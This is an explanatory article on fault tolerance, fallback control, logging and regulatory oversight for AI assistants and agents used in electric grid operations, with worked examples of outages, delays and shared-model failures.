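The conventional controller also has to work when the agent fails. If the controller breaks down once in 20 years on average and nobody notices until the next test, the formula for hidden valve failures (λτ/2) applies. The chance that the controller is broken when the utility needs it is 2.5% with yearly tests and 0.2% with monthly tests.

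Operators also need practice, because people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Running the reservoir without the agent one day a month would test the controller and train the staff, though electricity would cost slightly more on those days.

AI also adds new failure states to the plant. The guidance calls for operators to include these in their safety and incident procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. In practice, they would have to reopen the hazard analysis, as IEC 61508 requires after any modification that affects it.

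The guidance's own example shows how easily a hazard analysis can omit a risk. A fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The only risk the company lists is replacing equipment too early. It requires reliable detection but doesn't list missed failures as a risk. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. An AI that always missed one rare but dangerous kind of failure could still meet all three.

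The guidance is voluntary. CISA and ASD's ACSC also find a lack of AI standards written for operational technology (OT), because the current international ones mostly suit office IT. A malfunctioning office system can usually be restarted without hurting anyone, but that isn't always true of a pump or turbine. The three standards documents the agencies list, all from the European standards body ETSI, deal with security. The planned successor to TR 5469 should fill part of the gap.

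### The N-1 criterion

Power grids already have a fault-tolerance rule called the N-1 criterion. A grid with N elements in service must survive the loss of any single major element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) applies this principle in its mandatory standards.

Suppose a town draws 100 megawatts (MW) through two lines, each of which can carry 80 MW continuously. Each normally carries 50 MW. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW, so it overheats, its protection disconnects it and the town loses power. Under N-1, the two lines can therefore supply only 80 MW, even though their combined capacity is 160 MW.

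The utility could build a third line. A cheaper solution uses the time a line takes to overheat. Suppose each line can carry 100 MW for 15 minutes, and a local power station can deliver 30 MW ten minutes after an operator starts it. If the operator acts within five minutes, the load on the remaining line falls to 70 MW in time.

A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail, while N-1 requires the grid to keep running after the loss of any one component. The same rule applies to a line that fails once in ten years and one that fails every month. The N-1 approach suits AI agents because engineers can often work out what would happen if an agent failed, even when they can't tell how often it will.

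A power line fails in only a few ways, whereas an agent may send any command its permissions allow. Planners would have to plan for the most damaging of these commands. If the grid couldn't survive that command, they would have to reduce the agent's permissions.

### Loss, delay and wrong advice

Suppose the town's operator has an AI assistant that reads the alarms and recommends what to do. The operator can then decide within one minute of a line failure, instead of taking four minutes to work through the alarms unaided. The table shows when the power station would start to deliver power. The limit is 15 minutes.

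| What the assistant does | Time until power arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer at once | 1 + 10 = 11 minutes | The town keeps its power |
| Is unavailable, and the operator knows it | 4 + 10 = 14 minutes | The town keeps its power |
| Gives the right answer after five minutes, while the operator waits | 5 + 1 + 10 = 16 minutes | The town loses power |
| Recommends doing nothing, and the operator agrees | Never | The town loses power |

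In this example, a delay does more harm than a complete loss because the operator waits for an answer. If the operator had to start on the alarms when no answer arrived within 30 seconds, the total would be 14.5 minutes.

Wrong advice needs a different remedy. The assistant might recommend doing nothing because it used the line's winter rating, which is higher since cold air cools the line. A conventional program could compare the actual load with the rating now in force and start the power station on its own.

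Planners also have to consider the chance that the assistant and a line fail at the same time. If lines fail twice a year and the assistant is unavailable 0.5% of the time, the two failures coincide about once in 100 years, provided they are independent. But a storm that brings down a line can also cut the assistant's internet connection. If that happened in one line failure out of four, the operator would lose both about once every two years.

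Losing an AI assistant is more dangerous when operators don't notice. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and operators didn't realise for more than an hour. Several lines failed during that time, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An assistant therefore needs to send a regular signal that it is working, with an alarm that sounds if the signal stops.

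### Hours without a hosted model

Many agents depend on a model that runs on its supplier's computers, and suppliers commonly publish the percentage of time that such a service was available. If that share is A, the service is unavailable each year for

(1 − A) × 8,760 hours

| Uptime | Time lost per year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours |
| 99.5% | 44 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

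Outages in the utility's own connection add to the downtime. If the model is available 99.5% of the time and the connection 99.9%, the utility is without the model for about 52 hours a year.

The yearly figure also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A total of 44 hours could be one outage of nearly two days during a heatwave or about 2,600 outages of one minute each. The town's operator could cope with the short outages much more easily. Uptime also counts a system as available when it gives wrong answers.

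At 99.5% uptime, the model would be unavailable for one demand in 200 on average. If the equipment had no safe state to enter when the model was unavailable, these outages alone would rule out SIL 3, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 demands.

A utility can avoid relying on the internet by running an open-weight model on its own server. It also decides when to change the model, so the model can stay in service long enough to build up an operating record. But the utility has to maintain the server, a spare and a backup power supply.

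### What grid operators use and refuse

Published accounts from grid operators mostly describe AI as an advisory tool. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, concluded from its own trials that AI had enormous potential but would take time to realise it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give operators recommendations so they can decide faster.

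*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, recommends matching safeguards to the consequences of a mistake. The researchers accept more automation for customer energy reports, but think a utility may also need a fallback and manual control for grid protection that acts by itself.

They already list such protection among the commercial uses. It would adjust the settings of relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line, as grid conditions change. A wrong setting can go unnoticed until the next short circuit, when the relay may disconnect the wrong line or none at all.

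Stewart and colleagues also warn that a general-purpose model may make recommendations that ignore the physics of the grid, such as a change that pushes the voltage more than 5% from its nominal value. A conventional program can calculate the effects of each recommendation and reject any that break such limits. But if an agent's records don't show that a repair crew is working on a line, the agent could recommend switching it on, and the crew could be electrocuted even if the program found every voltage acceptable. Physical locks and earthing connections would have to protect the crew, and the agent must have no way to remove the locks or the connections.

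Uses of AI that seem harmless can also have serious consequences. Utilities use AI to draft social media posts, and Stewart and colleagues point out that customers now rely on social media for news about outages. If a utility wrongly posted that power would return by 8 pm, someone who depends on an oxygen machine might stay at home until its battery ran out.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, has built an alarm assistant called aLLarMa. Operators can ask it questions in plain English, such as a request for all voltage alarms at one substation, and it returns a diagram, a table and an explanation written by a language model. It can run on a laptop without an internet connection.

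EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes a design that keeps operational data separate from the language model, and claims that this eliminates hallucinations. The separation should help, because operators can check the model's explanation against the table of retrieved data, but "eliminates" is too strong. If the model misinterprets "since the storm began" and retrieves only the last hour's alarms, every row will be correct but the important alarm may be missing.

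EPRI has since added basic suggested actions to aLLarMa. A utility that approved the tool for looking up alarms would need to repeat its hazard analysis before using this feature, because operators might now act on wrong advice.

EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, uses a group of agents to run grid planning studies. An engineer approves the scope of each study beforehand and reviews the results. Because the agents work on a simulation, a mistake does no harm until someone applies the results to the real grid. That leaves time for a thorough check, which isn't always possible in a control room.

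Some utilities insist on keeping a simple form of control for themselves. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* describes Emerald AI software that reduces a data centre's electricity use when the grid is under strain, for example by pausing some of its computing. In a British test, it cut the load by more than a third in under a minute. Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California, plans a pilot with the software but demands full control of the breaker that can disconnect the data centre, a condition its chief operating officer called "non-negotiable".

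The breaker is a sound backup because it works even if the software doesn't act on the request. But Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI warned that a sudden stop could damage a data centre's sensitive hardware, and that the instant loss of a gigawatt-scale data centre would create other problems for the grid. A sudden 1,000 MW drop in demand raises the grid's frequency, so planners have to treat it as another contingency.

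Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to have AI agents carry out multistep processes on their own, while people remain accountable and manage the risks. It declined to tell reporters which processes, so outsiders can't tell whether a mistake would delay an invoice or affect the power supply.

### New York's inquiry

Regulators often don't know what utilities use AI for. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an inquiry into the use of AI by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission has so far ordered an inventory rather than an audit, despite the headline. Utilities must list every use of AI and disclose their policies for it. The commission will then compare those policies with common frameworks for managing AI.

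New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses generative AI or older machine learning, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. The utility National Grid said it would provide an inventory of its AI systems.

The commission already knew of some uses, including predicting outages and analyzing drone images to find trees that need trimming, but it acknowledged that the full extent was unclear. Its concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which is close to a lack of fault tolerance.

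An inventory of AI systems is a sensible start, because operators can't plan for the loss of a system they haven't listed. It should also give each system's supplier and model version, the commands it can send, and what replaces it when it fails. If a utility listed only "generative AI for outage management", that could refer to a program that drafts text messages or one that decides which neighbourhood gets its power back first.

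Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector in 2025, and expected rules to lag behind its adoption. In the European Union, an agent that switches load by itself would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

After a failure, investigators need a record of the information an agent had and the actions it took. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes one expert's judgement that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, what it had done or why.

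A broader survey by the security company Netwrix had similar results. It questioned 2,317 security professionals in 60 industries, and Utility Dive reports that about three-quarters of their organisations weren't fully overseeing what their AI tools' accounts did. Yet 41% let agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Netwrix sells software for managing such accounts, and the figures don't separate utilities from other companies.

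CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping timestamped records of an AI system's inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Suppose a breaker opens at 5:02 pm and the town loses power. If the agent uses an operator's account, the log shows only that the operator opened the breaker. A better log would show that the agent sent the command, that it had read a line load of 62 MW, and that this reading was 42 minutes old. Investigators could then look for the fault that stopped the readings from updating.

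Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each record takes up 50 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Getting the data out of purchased products is harder. Smaller utilities often buy software with AI built in and, as Stewart and colleagues note, rarely have the bargaining power to make suppliers change it.

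Even a complete record may not explain why an agent made a decision, because its written reasoning can be misleading. Investigators can learn more by rerunning the same model with a corrected reading to see whether its decision changes. If the model's answers vary between runs, they would have to repeat the test several times. The test requires the same version of the model, so a utility should keep a copy or have its supplier agree to keep one.

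### Overloaded operators and shared models

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. In 2022, CIGRE, an international association for power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid control, and its report addresses the growing volume of data and the mental load on operators. If a storm sets off 300 alarms and leaves a town with one line that would overheat after 15 minutes, an operator who takes five seconds to read each alarm would need 25 minutes to read them all.

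Data centres make the grid harder to predict because their demand depends on what users and AI systems are doing, while older forecasts rely mainly on the weather and the time of day. Utility Dive reports that Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. Stewart and colleagues think grid planning already involves more choices than people can process unaided.

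This is a good argument for giving operators help, but conventional software can provide some of that help, for example by grouping 50 alarms that have the same cause. AI may add to operators' workload if it raises false alarms. Stewart and colleagues also worry that operators who rely on AI may stop understanding the grid, which would make them less able to take over when the AI fails.

A hosted model used to run the grid also depends on the grid, because it needs electricity and a working network. Data centres have backup generators, but the telephone and internet equipment between them and the control room may run out of power during a long blackout. A utility's plan for restarting the grid should therefore work without a hosted model.

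Shared models create another problem, because the same update or misunderstanding can affect many utilities at once. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private generative AI system and now offers it to other rural electric cooperatives. The system gives small utilities a tool they might not be able to build themselves, and it may protect their data better than a public model, but a fault in it could affect all of its users.

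Suppose 40 utilities use the same agent to schedule their batteries. A weather service issues a forecast that is far too mild, so every agent saves its battery for the next day. That evening each utility is short of 25 MW, which would be easy to cover if it were the only one, but together they are short of 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and they all try to buy power from their neighbours at the same time.

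Each of the 40 utilities could satisfy N-1 in its own plan, because the plan treats the shortfall as local. The organisation that balances the whole region would have to plan for the loss of 1,000 MW, which it can do only if it knows the utilities share an agent. It could also ask the supplier to install updates at a few utilities first, and require some of the batteries to follow a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the agent.
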